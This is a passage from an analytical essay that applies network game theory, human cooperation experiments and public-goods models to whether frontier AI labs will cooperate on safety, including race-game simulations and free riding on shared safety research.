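The formula again compares players who compete to be imitated by the same neighbour. A cooperator's competitors are two steps away, so t₂ measures how much more often the cooperator bears the cost than they do. Its own helpers are one step away and its competitors' helpers are three, so t₃ − t₁ measures how much more help the cooperator gets.

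On a ring of six players, the meeting time is 5 for neighbors, 8 for players two places apart and 9 for players on opposite sides. A one-step walk always ends at a neighbor, so t₁ is 5. A two-step walk returns to its start half the time and otherwise ends two places away, so t₂ is 4. A three-step walk ends at a neighbor three-quarters of the time and otherwise on the opposite side, so t₃ is 6. The threshold is 4/(6 − 5) = 4, the same as before.

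Allen and colleagues then calculated the threshold for every possible connected network of up to seven players with equally strong ties:

| Players | Possible networks | Positive threshold | No finite threshold | Negative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| 6 | 112 | 43 | 4 | 65 |
| 7 | 853 | 400 | 3 | 450 |

Cooperation can have the advantage in fewer than half of the networks of each small size, but the share was 71% among 1.3 million randomly generated networks of 100 to 150 players. Both the number of ties and their arrangement matter. Some six-player networks have the same list of degrees (the number of ties each player has) but different thresholds for cooperation.

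A star never supports cooperation in this model, because a walk from an outer player reaches the hub after one step and again after three, so t₁ and t₃ are equal. But six labs could instead form two small stars with linked hubs, where each hub has two other partners. By Allen and colleagues' formula for joined stars, the threshold is then about 3.3, lower than the ring's.

"Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure" (Allen et al., 2017) found that strong ties between pairs help cooperation most. Suppose six labs all deal with one another, but each has one partner to which its tie is w times as strong as its other ties. The benefit-to-cost ratio above which cooperation is favored is then (w + 4)²/((w − 2)² − 6), which is positive only if w is above about 4.4. This threshold is 27 when w is 5, 3.4 when w is 10, and 1.8 when w is 20. Close partnerships can protect cooperation even in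 a complete network because partners mostly help and copy each other, so a cooperating pair keeps most of the benefit it creates.

The 2025 testing exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic was a partnership of this kind, though a single exchange hardly makes a tie ten times as strong as the others. The two labs would also have to be much more likely to copy each other than to copy anyone else. That is less plausible, because a lab can read about any rival's success in the news.

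Allen and colleagues extended their formula to cases in which players help one set of neighbours and copy another. If six labs help only their neighbours in a ring, but each may copy any of the other five, the formula gives −5, the same as for a complete network. The ring doesn't protect cooperators in this case, because every lab can copy a successful defector anywhere in the ring.

### Students on a grid

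Experimenters have tested whether people behave as these models assume. In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) divided 400 biology students in Germany into 25 groups of 16. Each group played on a four-by-four grid whose opposite edges joined, so everyone had four neighbours. In 15 groups, the neighbours stayed the same for all 25 rounds. In the other ten, the experimenters reshuffled everyone's position after each round.

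Each student chose one action towards all four neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid each student €0.30 per neighbour, and mutual defection paid €0.10. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector got €0.40 and the cooperator got nothing. Cooperating therefore cost a student €0.10 per neighbour and gave that neighbour €0.30.

In an experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, cooperation began at 70.0% with fixed neighbours and 70.6% with shuffled ones. It fell under both arrangements, and they found no significant difference between the two over the course of the game. Stable clusters of cooperators never formed in the groups with fixed neighbours, where a player and all four neighbours were cooperating in only 45 cases, compared with 1,400 in which all five were defecting.

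The students also experimented too much for clusters to last. Cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 28% of the time, and defectors whose neighbours all defected switched to cooperation 25% of the time. At first, 62% of choices were the ones a player copying the most successful neighbour would have made.

Even that figure probably exaggerates how much players imitated each other. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the same data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* and pointed out that the most successful neighbour was nearly always a defector, so anyone who defected for any reason seemed to be imitating that neighbour. When they randomly reassigned the neighbours, the apparent rate of imitation fell only slightly.

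### Twelve hundred people at once

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment on much larger networks. One group of 625 people played on a 25-by-25 grid with four neighbours each, and another 604 people played on an uneven network with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. The payoffs were the 7, 10 and 0 from the grid example above, and simulations with such payoffs had predicted a high level of cooperation.

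On both networks, cooperation fell quickly from about 60% to about 40%, then drifted down to around 30%. The same players then played a second stage in which their neighbours changed every round, and cooperation started at about the level where the first stage had ended. Since everyone played the stages in the same order, low cooperation in the second may partly reflect what players had learned in the first.

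People responded to what their neighbours had done. Their neighbours' earnings made no difference, even though they were shown on the screen. People who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had also cooperated, but people who had just defected were, if anything, less likely to cooperate in that situation, perhaps because there were more people to exploit. Researchers call this moody conditional cooperation.

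Clusters of cooperators cannot expand through imitation when players at the edge do not copy cooperators who earn more. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) simulated a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, based on how people had behaved in experiments. Cooperation settled at the same level on very different networks and in a well-mixed population.

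### An experiment in which structure helped

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) suspected that earlier experimenters had mostly chosen payoffs for which the theory predicted that cooperation would fail. They placed players on rings with one, two or three neighbours on each side and compared the results with the rule b/c > k.

In the first experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds on a ring, with two neighbours each and a benefit six times the cost. With fixed neighbours, cooperation stayed high and showed no significant downward trend. When the experimenters reshuffled the ring every round, cooperation fell, and in the second half of the game it was significantly lower than on the fixed ring (p = 0.039).

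In the second experiment, 1,163 people played 15 rounds online in groups of about 24. Rand and colleagues gave each player two, four or six neighbours and set the benefit of cooperating at two, four or six times its cost. In the three combinations where the benefit-cost ratio (b/c) was greater than the number of neighbours (k), cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game. In the other six it kept falling. By the last round, cooperation was significantly higher in the combinations that satisfied the b/c > k rule (p = 0.002), and the difference remained significant after controlling for the benefit-cost ratio itself (p = 0.047).

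The cooperators formed clusters only where b/c was above k, and in those groups defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. Players there also experimented less. A cooperator whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 5.1% of the time, compared with 14.1% in the other groups.

### How far the results fit together

Most of the failures fit the rule. The finite formula strengthens the case against the German experiment because it raises the threshold for a group of 16 from 4 to 7.

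| Experiment | Players per network | k | Finite threshold | Actual b/c | Did cooperation hold up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 7 | 3 | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, grid | 625 | 4 | 4.04 | 5.67 | No |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | About 8 | 2 | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| Rand and colleagues, online | About 24 | 2 | 2.2 | 2, 4 or 6 | At 4 and 6 |
| Rand and colleagues, online | About 24 | 4 | 5.5 | 2, 4 or 6 | At 6 |
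| Rand and colleagues, online | About 24 | 6 | 11 | 2, 4 or 6 | No |

The 5.67 for the grid is an equivalent value, because the grid's payoffs do not divide neatly into a benefit and a cost. The online results come from pooled comparisons, so the evidence for any single combination is weaker than it may appear in the table.

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, also found no significant effect of network structure. Rand and colleagues calculate that the players in that study had five neighbours and a ratio of only 2.67, so the rule also predicted this result.

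The Spanish grid is the important exception, because cooperation collapsed there even though the grid satisfied the rule. Rand and colleagues object that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once, and that the players were high-school students, who may have experimented more than adults. The first objection is only partly convincing, because a grid of 625 people contains many neighbourhoods too far apart to affect each other much, and the uneven network gave the same result.

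Experimentation is a better explanation. It breaks up clusters, which raises the ratio that cooperation needs. Rand and colleagues calculate that if players switch at random 5.1% of the time, the threshold for four neighbours rises from 4 to 4.99. A moderately higher rate among the Spanish students could have raised the threshold above 5.67. This could reconcile the two experiments, but the explanation came after the results, and nobody tested it by running the Spanish game with older players.

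The experiments also disagree about why people cooperate. The rule comes from a model in which players copy successful neighbours, but Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that players ignored their neighbours' earnings. Rand and colleagues suggest that the rule might work for another reason. When b is greater than kc, the benefit from one cooperating neighbour covers the whole cost of cooperating. Someone who is willing to cooperate as long as they don't lose by it will therefore keep cooperating, without copying anyone, if at least one neighbour does the same.

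An experiment that kept b/c above k but hid neighbours' earnings could separate the two explanations. If cooperation persisted, imitation of success could not be the reason. The second explanation would be more relevant to labs, since an executive can work out whether one reliable partner is enough to cover the cost of a safety programme. But it would support cooperation only by labs content to break even, and a lab that wanted the highest payoff would still defect.

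### Choosing partners

People cooperate more reliably when they can choose whom to deal with. *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) compared fixed networks with networks that players could change. Nearly 800 volunteers played in groups of 20 to 30, according to the Harvard Gazette (2011).

The benefit was only twice the cost and players had about three neighbours on average, so the rule predicted that cooperation would fail on a fixed network. Cooperation did decline there, as it did when the experimenters reshuffled the ties or let players change them only occasionally. It stayed high when players could change their ties often. They dropped defectors and formed new ties with cooperators, which gave everybody a reason to cooperate.

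A player who can cut a single tie can punish a defector and go on helping everyone else. In the fixed-grid model, a player had to take the same action towards every neighbour, so somebody with three cooperating neighbours and one defector could punish the defector only by hurting the other three as well.

*Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) found that both cooperation and selfishness spread between neighbours in fixed networks, but only selfishness spread in changing ones. Cooperation in changing networks therefore probably lasts because cooperators keep their partners, not because others imitate them.

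Being able to move away isn't enough to increase cooperation. Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015), in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, let people move around a partly empty grid, where they could change their surroundings but not pick individual partners. Mobility had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, as those at the edges grew tired of being cheated.

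Some of the benefit of choosing partners may come from information about their past behavior. *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* points out that earlier experiments did not separate the effect of being free to change ties from the effect of reputation. If players can see how others have behaved, they may cooperate to protect their own reputations as well as to avoid losing ties. Labs would have to get that information from evaluators or published audits.

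A lab can choose its partners for some purposes. OpenAI could stop sharing test results with a company that broke its promises and go on sharing them with Anthropic and Google. But it can't cut the ties that make the company dangerous, because the company would still compete for OpenAI's customers and could still cause an accident that harmed everyone. In the 2011 experiment, choosing partners helped only when players could do it often. Labs that need months to negotiate or leave a joint testing programme may be closer to the condition in which cooperation declined.

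## Highly connected players and unequal networks

Every player on the grids and rings of the previous section has the same number of ties. In many real networks, most players have a few ties and a handful have dozens. Santos and Pacheco reported in 2005 that simulated players cooperate much more on such unequal networks. They used scale-free networks, in which the number of players with k ties falls off as a power of k, so a few players have far more ties than average.

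### Why a hub gains from cooperating

Suppose two cooperators get 1 each, a defector gets 1.5 from a cooperator, and every other payoff is zero. A cooperating hub and a defecting hub are connected, and each has ten other partners that deal only with that hub.

| | Cooperating hub earns | Defecting hub earns |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each hub's partners cooperate | 5 | 9 |
| All partners have copied their own hub | 10 | 1.5 |

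The defecting hub earns more at first. But no partner earns more than 1.5, so both groups of partners copy their hub. The defecting hub's partners become defectors, which leaves it nobody to exploit except the other hub. If it then compares itself with the cooperating hub, it switches to cooperation. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* uses a pair of hubs like this one to explain cooperation on scale-free networks.

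Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007) observed this in a simulation, reported in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*. The last defecting hub began cooperating after about 16,000 rounds, and overall cooperation jumped soon afterwards as its partners followed.

However, a hub that has just switched to cooperating may go back to defecting. In the example, it earns only 1, from the other hub, while each of its ten defecting partners earns 1.5 from it, so it may copy one of them. According to *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, cooperation survives this stage more easily if hubs reconsider their behaviour less often than other players do, which gives their partners time to start cooperating too.

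Ties to other cooperating hubs also help. With two such ties, the converted hub would earn 2, enough for its partners to start copying it. *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) compared scale-free networks with the same numbers of ties in different arrangements, and found the most cooperation where the biggest hubs were tied to each other. However, *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* (2021) finds that once one hub defects, direct ties can spread defection to the others.

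Santos and colleagues also show that a player's number of ties can affect its payoff more than its behaviour does. Suppose a cooperator and a defector each have two defecting neighbours. With the payoffs above, if both have four ties, the cooperator earns 2 and the defector 3. If the cooperator has 20 ties instead, it earns 18. Their results held for populations of up to 100,000, but became less clear at around 100 players because of chance. Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017), in *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, found that moderately unequal networks did better than both more equal and more unequal ones.

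### The race game on four networks

Cimpeanu and colleagues applied this idea to AI by running Han and colleagues' race game on four kinds of network.

| Network | Players | Ties per player |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100 | 99 |
| Square lattice | 1,024 | 4 |
| Scale-free, few triangles | 1,000 | 4 on average |
| Scale-free, many triangles | 1,000 | 4 on average |

The scale-free networks grew one player at a time. In one kind, each newcomer formed two ties, favoring players that already had many. In the other, each newcomer picked an existing tie at random and formed ties with the players at both ends, which produced many triangles. A network with many triangles is highly clustered, meaning a player's partners are often partners of each other.

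Each developer was either always safe or always unsafe. It played the race game separately with every neighbour and added up the payoffs. A randomly chosen developer then compared its total with that of a random neighbour and copied the neighbour with probability

1/(1 + e^(own total − neighbour's total)).

In a short race, where totals differ by tens or hundreds, this makes a player almost certain to copy a richer neighbour. Even a gap of 10 gives a 99.995% probability of copying.

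The prize, revenue and cost of precautions were the same as in the earlier example, and in the results below a careless developer was 1.5 times as fast as a careful one. Short races took 100 rounds and long ones a million. When Cimpeanu and colleagues fixed the chance per round that customers found out about skipped precautions, they set it at 50% for short races and 60% for long ones. They generated ten versions of each scale-free network and ran each setting 25 times on every version.

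Developers on the lattice behaved much as they did on the complete network, except that they acted a little more safely near the top of the dilemma zone, the range of risk in which everyone would be better off being careful, but carelessness still spreads. Giving each developer eight neighbours instead of four did not make them act more safely.

In the short race, developers on scale-free networks acted safely over a much wider range of risk, and clustering widened it further. The improvement was greatest at high probabilities of disaster within the dilemma zone, such as 0.65, where hubs were noticeably safer than other developers. The networks didn't help near the bottom of the zone, so Cimpeanu and colleagues still recommend regulating short races.

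The model's payoffs suggest why risk matters so much. At a disaster probability of 0.5, a careful hub with 30 careful partners earns 1,530 per round, and a careless hub with 30 careless partners earns about 1,150. The careless hub still loses by making its partners careless, but it keeps about three-quarters of what the careful hub earns, whereas the defecting hub in the first example lost nearly everything. The gap narrows as the disaster probability falls, and below about 0.33 the careless hub earns more.

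### The long race

Cimpeanu and colleagues say in their summary that unequal networks reduce unsafe behaviour in both short and long races. In their more detailed account, however, unequal networks sometimes increased unsafe behaviour in the long race, mostly where such behaviour made developers richer as a group but occasionally where it made them poorer. Clustering strengthened these effects.

The long race is a different game from the short one, as its payoffs per round show:

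| Long race, 60% chance of exposure | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Unsafe against safe | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Safe against unsafe | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| Both unsafe | 1.16 | 0.90 |

A developer earns more by taking precautions whatever its rival does, because customers who find out about a careless developer give all their business to the careful one. Yet at p = 0.1, developers would earn more if they were all careless than if they were all careful. Cimpeanu and colleagues treat this as a case where safety holds back useful innovation, though their payoffs don't include harm to the public.

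Hubs in the long race tended to be unsafe at both levels of risk, probably because players copy others based on total earnings, not earnings per tie. At p = 0.3, a careless hub with 30 careless partners earns 27 in total, while a careful player with two ties can earn at most about 4. The careful player does far better per tie but still copies the hub. An unequal network can therefore keep a bad practice going just because a well-connected player has adopted it.

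### Players that never stop being safe

Cimpeanu and colleagues made some developers permanently safe, calling them "safety zealots", and started with the hubs, the developers with the most ties. In the short race at p = 0.5, safety rose sharply as they converted the hubs, then more slowly as they converted developers with a medium number of ties, and soon levelled off. Starting with this middle group instead did not produce the same jump.

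In the long race, making the single best-connected developer out of a thousand permanently safe was usually enough to make the whole population safe. But the careful strategy was already the better one for every developer in that race, so the others sacrificed nothing by adopting it. The hub's commitment only had to remove a rich, careless example that they might otherwise copy.

On a complete network, Cimpeanu and colleagues made 10% of the players permanently safe and saw very little effect on the rest. That result is more relevant to the five American frontier labs, which all compete with one another. Suppose one of the five is permanently safe in the short race at p = 0.5:

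| Behaviour of the other four | One of them earns by being safe | One of them earns by being unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| The rest are unsafe | 56 | 190 |
| The rest are safe | 204 | 302 |

In either case, each of the four does better by being unsafe. If all four are unsafe, the committed lab earns only 7, so its example gives other labs little reason to choose safety.

Extra support for the committed players brought only slight improvements, even on unequal networks. Cimpeanu and colleagues tried speeding up hubs that always played safe and, separately, giving them enough money that any neighbour would copy them. The model lets a committed hub keep all its ties however badly it does. In practice, a lab that kept losing races would lose its customers and eventually its position as a hub.

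### Dividing by the number of ties

These benefits all depend on adding up payoffs across ties. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's total payoff by its number of ties, the scale-free networks gave nearly the same results as the complete network and the lattice. Slight gains remained in the short race's dilemma zone, and in part of the long race the scale-free networks became less safe than the other two.

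For example, in the short race at p = 0.5, a careful hub has 30 ties, 29 of them to careful partners. Its one careless partner has a second tie, to another careless developer.

| | Careful hub | Careless partner | Who copies whom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs added up | 1,481 | 114 | The partner copies the hub |
| Payoffs divided by ties | 49 | 57 | The hub copies the partner |

The hub looks successful in the first row because it plays 30 games and the partner plays two. Dividing each payoff by the player's number of ties removes that advantage and shows that the careless partner earns more per game. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures* (Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert, 2014) explains that the division has little effect on a lattice because it shrinks everyone's payoff by the same factor.

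Szolnoki and colleagues studied what happens between these extremes. They gave each player a payoff of

α × total + (1 − α) × total/ties,

so α = 1 counts the whole total and α = 0 counts only the average. At α = 1, cooperation dominated for every temptation they tried, up to twice the reward for mutual cooperation. At α = 0, cooperators practically died out once the temptation exceeded 1.2 times that reward. Cooperation declined steadily in between, yet cooperators usually kept hold of the hubs until α was almost zero, and behaviour went on spreading from hubs to smaller players. In the example above, an α of just 0.01 puts the careful hub back in front, 64 to 57.

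Maintaining ties can also reduce a player's payoff. In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, Masuda deducted a fixed amount for each tie in a game where mutual cooperation gave each player 1. This made no difference on an equal network, where everyone lost the same amount. On scale-free networks, a deduction of about 0.24 was enough to make players with many ties tend to copy those with few, because players with more ties now tended to earn less. At a deduction of 1, unequal networks no longer had an advantage in supporting cooperation.

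### Do a lab's gains add up?

In the AI race itself, payoffs mostly do not add up across competitors as they do in the network model, which awards a separate prize for every pair. Five careful labs would share ten prizes in the model, but if the prize is a lasting lead in AI, there is only one. Each additional rival makes a lab less likely to win it and takes some of its customers. A lab's payoff from racing therefore shrinks as it gains competitors, which is further from the favourable version of the model than dividing payoffs by the number of ties would be.

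Some gains do accumulate. A company that competes in several separate markets can profit in all of them. Google, for instance, earns money from search, advertising, cloud computing and AI models. Cimpeanu and colleagues have such companies in mind when they argue that real competition is unequal. The reputation a lab earns with one customer may also help it win another.

Hubs in the model earn high total payoffs because they have many opponents. The biggest AI company's revenue comes from its customers, and it would not grow if more rivals appeared. Executives probably do compare companies by total revenue or market value, not by profit per competitor, and this would lead labs to imitate the biggest company. But it does not justify summing a lab's payoffs across its rivals.

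### Looking for a hub

Each of the five American frontier labs competes with the other four, so they all have the same degree and none is a hub in the network of competition. A leading lab stands out in revenue and public attention.

Maciejewski and colleagues point out that under some copying rules, hubs spread their behaviour more than other players do, even when payoffs have no effect. If three players stand in a line and each sometimes copies a random neighbour, the two at the ends can only copy the one in the middle, while the middle player divides its copying between them. A lab that every rival watches closely is in a similar position, and its careless practices can spread as easily as its careful ones.

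Chip makers and cloud companies also have many ties, but as suppliers. Nvidia supplies most of the labs, but it doesn't choose between careful and careless training of a frontier model, and OpenAI cannot become safer by copying how Nvidia designs chips. Nvidia also doesn't win a race when a careful customer finishes first, and it would probably sell more chips if all its customers hurried. A supplier could still influence the labs by attaching safety conditions to its sales, but the hub model doesn't include this kind of bargaining power.

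Google is a harder case because it both rents out computing power and trains frontier models. Anthropic or OpenAI could copy its safety practices, as they could copy any rival's. Its cloud business gives it more ties, but buying computing power from Google does not make a lab more likely to imitate Google's models.

### Do rivals follow a leading lab?

Amodei makes a claim similar to the hub theory. In his "Race to the Top", a lab with responsible practices attracts talented people and puts pressure on its competitors to match it. He says similar pressure sometimes comes through customers and the media. He thinks a leading lab can "pull others upward with more force", though a lab that isn't leading can still pull them upward to some extent. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

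The best test is probably the spread of published safety frameworks. In these, a lab describes the dangerous abilities it will test for and the precautions those abilities would require. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Meta and xAI published frameworks or drafts in February 2025.

That order fits Amodei's account, but governments were also pressing companies to publish safety policies. Britain asked leading companies to do so before its AI summit in November 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, and Meta and xAI published theirs only afterward. Imitation is more plausible for OpenAI, which followed within three months, than for companies keeping a promise to governments.

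Even the favourable part of this history doesn't match the hub model. In 2023 OpenAI had far more users and revenue than Anthropic, so the practice spread from a smaller company to a larger one. Copying whoever earns most can't explain that, but competition for researchers can, since a small lab can hire people away from a big one.

The frameworks also spread more successfully than the demanding promises inside them. OpenAI's April 2025 revision said that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Both decisions suggest that a leading lab also watches what the others do. *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (2026) finds a similar weakness in simulated hubs. When players conform to their neighbours as well as copying success, a hub's high payoff no longer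 reliably keeps it from following its neighbours.

In a more recent case, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators 17 days before the White House accord, which Amodei says "advocated similar steps across the industry". But the accord did not commit the rivals that signed it to the employee-like access that Anthropic gave its evaluators. The Hugging Face break-in and the staff petition had also put pressure on the companies by then, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic's example contributed.

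Experiments with people give little support to the idea that players imitate success. The unequal network in the Spanish experiment produced no more cooperation than the grid, and *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) notes that participants in such experiments did not copy neighbours who earned more. Companies may study their competitors' profits more carefully than students in an experiment do, but they can also choose which of a competitor's many practices to copy, whereas a player in the hub model has only one behaviour to copy. A rival impressed by Anthropic's growth could copy its coding products and ignore its safety rules.

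Amodei's recruiting mechanism could be tested more directly by checking whether the labs that lost the most recruits to Anthropic were the quickest to adopt the responsible practices that Anthropic adopted first. A fair test would cover every such practice, including those no rival took up.

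## Who benefits from whose safety work

When a lab does good safety work, its rivals may copy it, but they may also do less of their own. If Anthropic publishes a reliable way to catch a model lying, OpenAI can use the method without repeating the research. Economists call two players' efforts substitutes when more effort by one reduces the other's incentive to make an effort.

### When one lab's work replaces another's

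Bramoullé and Kranton (2007), in *Public goods in networks*, studied players whose efforts benefit themselves and their neighbours. Each player looks at what its neighbours provide and decides how much to add. In the version they set out in *Games Played on Networks* (2015), when neighbours' effort is as good as a player's own, the player earns

b(own effort + neighbours' effort) − κ × own effort,

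where κ is the cost of a unit of effort and b is a benefit that grows more and more slowly. A player adds effort until another unit is worth less to it than κ. Suppose that point comes at 1 unit. A player whose neighbours provide 0.3 then adds 0.7, and one whose neighbours provide 1 or more adds nothing.

In a star of five labs, four outer labs exchange findings only with the centre. If each lab's benefit is 2 × √(effort within reach) and each unit of effort costs 1, a lab adds effort only until 1 unit is within reach.

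| | Centre's effort | Each outer lab's effort | Centre's payoff | Each outer lab's payoff | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium: centre provides | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Equilibrium: outer labs provide | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Best for the group | 25 | 0 | −15 | 10 | 25 |

Bramoullé and Kranton proved that every network has an equilibrium like the first two rows, in which some players specialise in providing and the rest free ride. No two providers are tied to each other, and every free rider is tied to at least one provider. The group does slightly better when the centre provides, because the four outer labs then don't duplicate research. It does much worse in both equilibria than in the last row, because a provider ignores what its neighbours gain.

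The better equilibrium is also fragile. Suppose each outer lab does 0.05 units of work for reasons of its own. The centre then needs to do only 0.8, so each outer lab raises its work to 0.2. The centre cuts back to 0.2 in response, each outer lab goes up to 0.8, and the centre stops altogether. The other equilibrium survives a similar disturbance, because four working neighbours give the centre far more than it needs.

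The equilibrium in which the centre does all the work disappears if a neighbour's work is worth even slightly less to a lab than its own. When a unit of a neighbour's work is worth 0.2 units of a lab's own, the centre does 0.24 units and each outer lab does 0.95. In this model a hub does the least because it has the most neighbours to rely on, whereas the hubs in the previous section spread good behaviour because others copied them.

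Published findings reach all five American frontier labs, so their network is complete. If those findings are perfect substitutes, the five labs together do 1 unit of work, the same as a single lab would do if it had no rivals. Adding a tie can even leave a group worse off. For example, two separate stars, each with a central lab that does the work and four outer labs that use it, have a total payoff of 18. If a tie joins the two centres, one can rely on the other's work and stop doing its own. Its four outer labs must then do their own work, and the total payoff falls to about 17.5, the highest possible in any equilibrium of the joined network.

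Some safety work instead encourages rivals to do more of their own. A good tool for inspecting a model's internal workings, for example, may do this by making their research more productive. If each unit of work by a neighbour raises the amount a lab wants to do by 0.2 units, the lab at the centre of the star does 2.14 units and each outer lab does 1.43. The effect of publishing a result therefore depends on whether it gives other labs an answer, which replaces their work, or a better way to look for one, which encourages it.

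### What the labs could gain together

In Bramoullé and Kranton's model, players choose their effort separately. *A Network Approach to Public Goods* (Elliott and Golub, 2019) instead examines when a group could agree on extra effort that would benefit every member. It assumes that each player has already done all the work that is worth doing for its own benefit, so doing more by itself would leave it worse off.

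Their test starts with a table called the benefits matrix. For labs A and B, take what A gains from one more unit of B's effort and divide it by what one more unit of its own effort costs A. An entry of 0.6 means that A would do up to 0.6 units of work in return for one unit from B. Here is the matrix for three labs that all value one another's work at 0.6:

| | A's effort | B's effort | C's effort |
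|---|---|---|---|
| Gain to A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gain to B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Gain to C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

If each lab does one more unit of safety work, each pays 1 and receives 1.2. That 1.2 is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the return per unit of cost that all the labs can get at the same time. When it exceeds 1, all the labs can gain from a joint increase. If the labs valued one another's work at 0.4, each would pay 1 and receive 0.8, and no joint increase would benefit them all. As labs do more, further effort usually becomes less valuable, so the eigenvalue falls. When it reaches 1, no change in effort can help one lab without hurting another.

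An agreement may need more than two members. Any two of the three labs that value one another's work at 0.6 have an eigenvalue of 0.6, which is below 1, so neither would gain by trading effort without the third. If five labs all benefit equally from one another, each needs to value a unit of a rival's work at just over 0.25 for them to gain from an agreement.

In a star network of five labs with mutual benefits of 0.6, the largest eigenvalue is 0.6 × √4 = 1.2. Equal contributions would fail, because an outer lab would put in 1 unit and receive only 0.6 from the centre. The centre, which would do the least on its own, therefore has to do the most under an agreement. If it does two units for every unit an outer lab does, each outer lab puts in 1 and receives 1.2, while the centre puts in 2 and receives 2.4.

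| Who takes part | Largest eigenvalue | Can everyone gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Centre and four outer labs | 1.20 | Yes |
| Centre and three outer labs | 1.04 | Yes, barely |
| Centre and two outer labs | 0.85 | No |
| Four outer labs without the centre | 0 | No |

An evaluator that gives several labs its findings in return for access to their models could be the centre of such a star network. If it withdrew, the exchange would end for labs that did not also share directly with each other.

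A player can be essential even if it has little to offer. In an example from Elliott and Golub, a unit of player 3's effort is worth 7 units to player 1 and 6 to player 2, and a unit of player 1's effort is worth 5 to player 2. Neither player 1 nor player 2 can benefit player 3. A unit of player 4's effort is worth only 0.5 to each of the other three, and a unit of effort from any of them is worth 0.5 to player 4. Yet no agreement can benefit everyone without player 4, because every cycle that returns benefits to the players who provide them runs through it.

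A leading lab may be in player 3's position. Its safety research could be worth a great deal to a lab that is far behind and has no useful research to offer in return. Providing it would produce a net gain overall, but the leader would lose. A payment from the weaker lab or a government could solve this problem, though the basic model covers only exchanges of effort. Nobody has measured these entries for real labs, and executives have a reason to understate how much they value a rival's work if their answer affects what they must contribute.

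### Total effort, the best contribution and the weakest

Both models add up the work that reaches a player. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that some public goods depend instead on the largest single contribution or on the smallest. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied this distinction to the security of computer systems. If a city has one wall, its defence may depend on everyone's combined labour. If it has several walls and only the highest matters, its defence depends on the largest contribution. If attackers will come over the lowest part of a single wall, its defence depends on the smallest contribution.

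Suppose five labs can each buy effort at a cost of 1 per unit, and the probability of failure is e^(−x), where x is their total, best or weakest effort. Every lab values success at 10 in the first pair of columns, but one lab values it at only 2 in the second pair.

| What counts | Equal stakes: each acts alone | Equal stakes: best for the group | One low stake: each acts alone | One low stake: best for the group |
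|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2.4% |
| Best contribution | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2.4% |
| Weakest contribution | 10% | 10% | 50% | 12% |

When safety depends on total effort or on the best single contribution, the failure rate depends on whichever lab has the most to gain relative to its costs, and the others can free ride. A lab with a low stake does no harm, but the labs still do much less than would be best for the group. When safety depends on the weakest contribution, free riding is pointless, because a lab that does less lowers everyone's safety, including its own. Labs with equal stakes can then reach the best outcome without enforcement, although the table assumes that they trust one another to do so. They could also all do nothing, since no lab gains by being the only careful one. The main problem in this case is a lab with a low stake, because it sets the level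 of safety for everyone.

*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested these incentives with participants who chose their contributions one after another. As the theory predicted, they free rode least when the smallest contribution determined the outcome for everyone and most when the largest did.

The order of moves matters because a lab that moves first may either set an example or leave the work to others. If total effort counts and two labs value success at 10 and 9, the lab that values it at 10 can publicly commit to doing nothing. The other then does all the work, and the failure rate rises from 10% to 11%. If the weakest contribution counts, the first lab can choose a high level of care, knowing that the other will match it until more care is no longer worth the effort. Leading by example should therefore work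 better for containment, which depends on the least careful lab, than for research, where efforts add up. But Varian's model does not include a race, and a real rival might prefer to take advantage of the leader's caution.

### Three kinds of safety work

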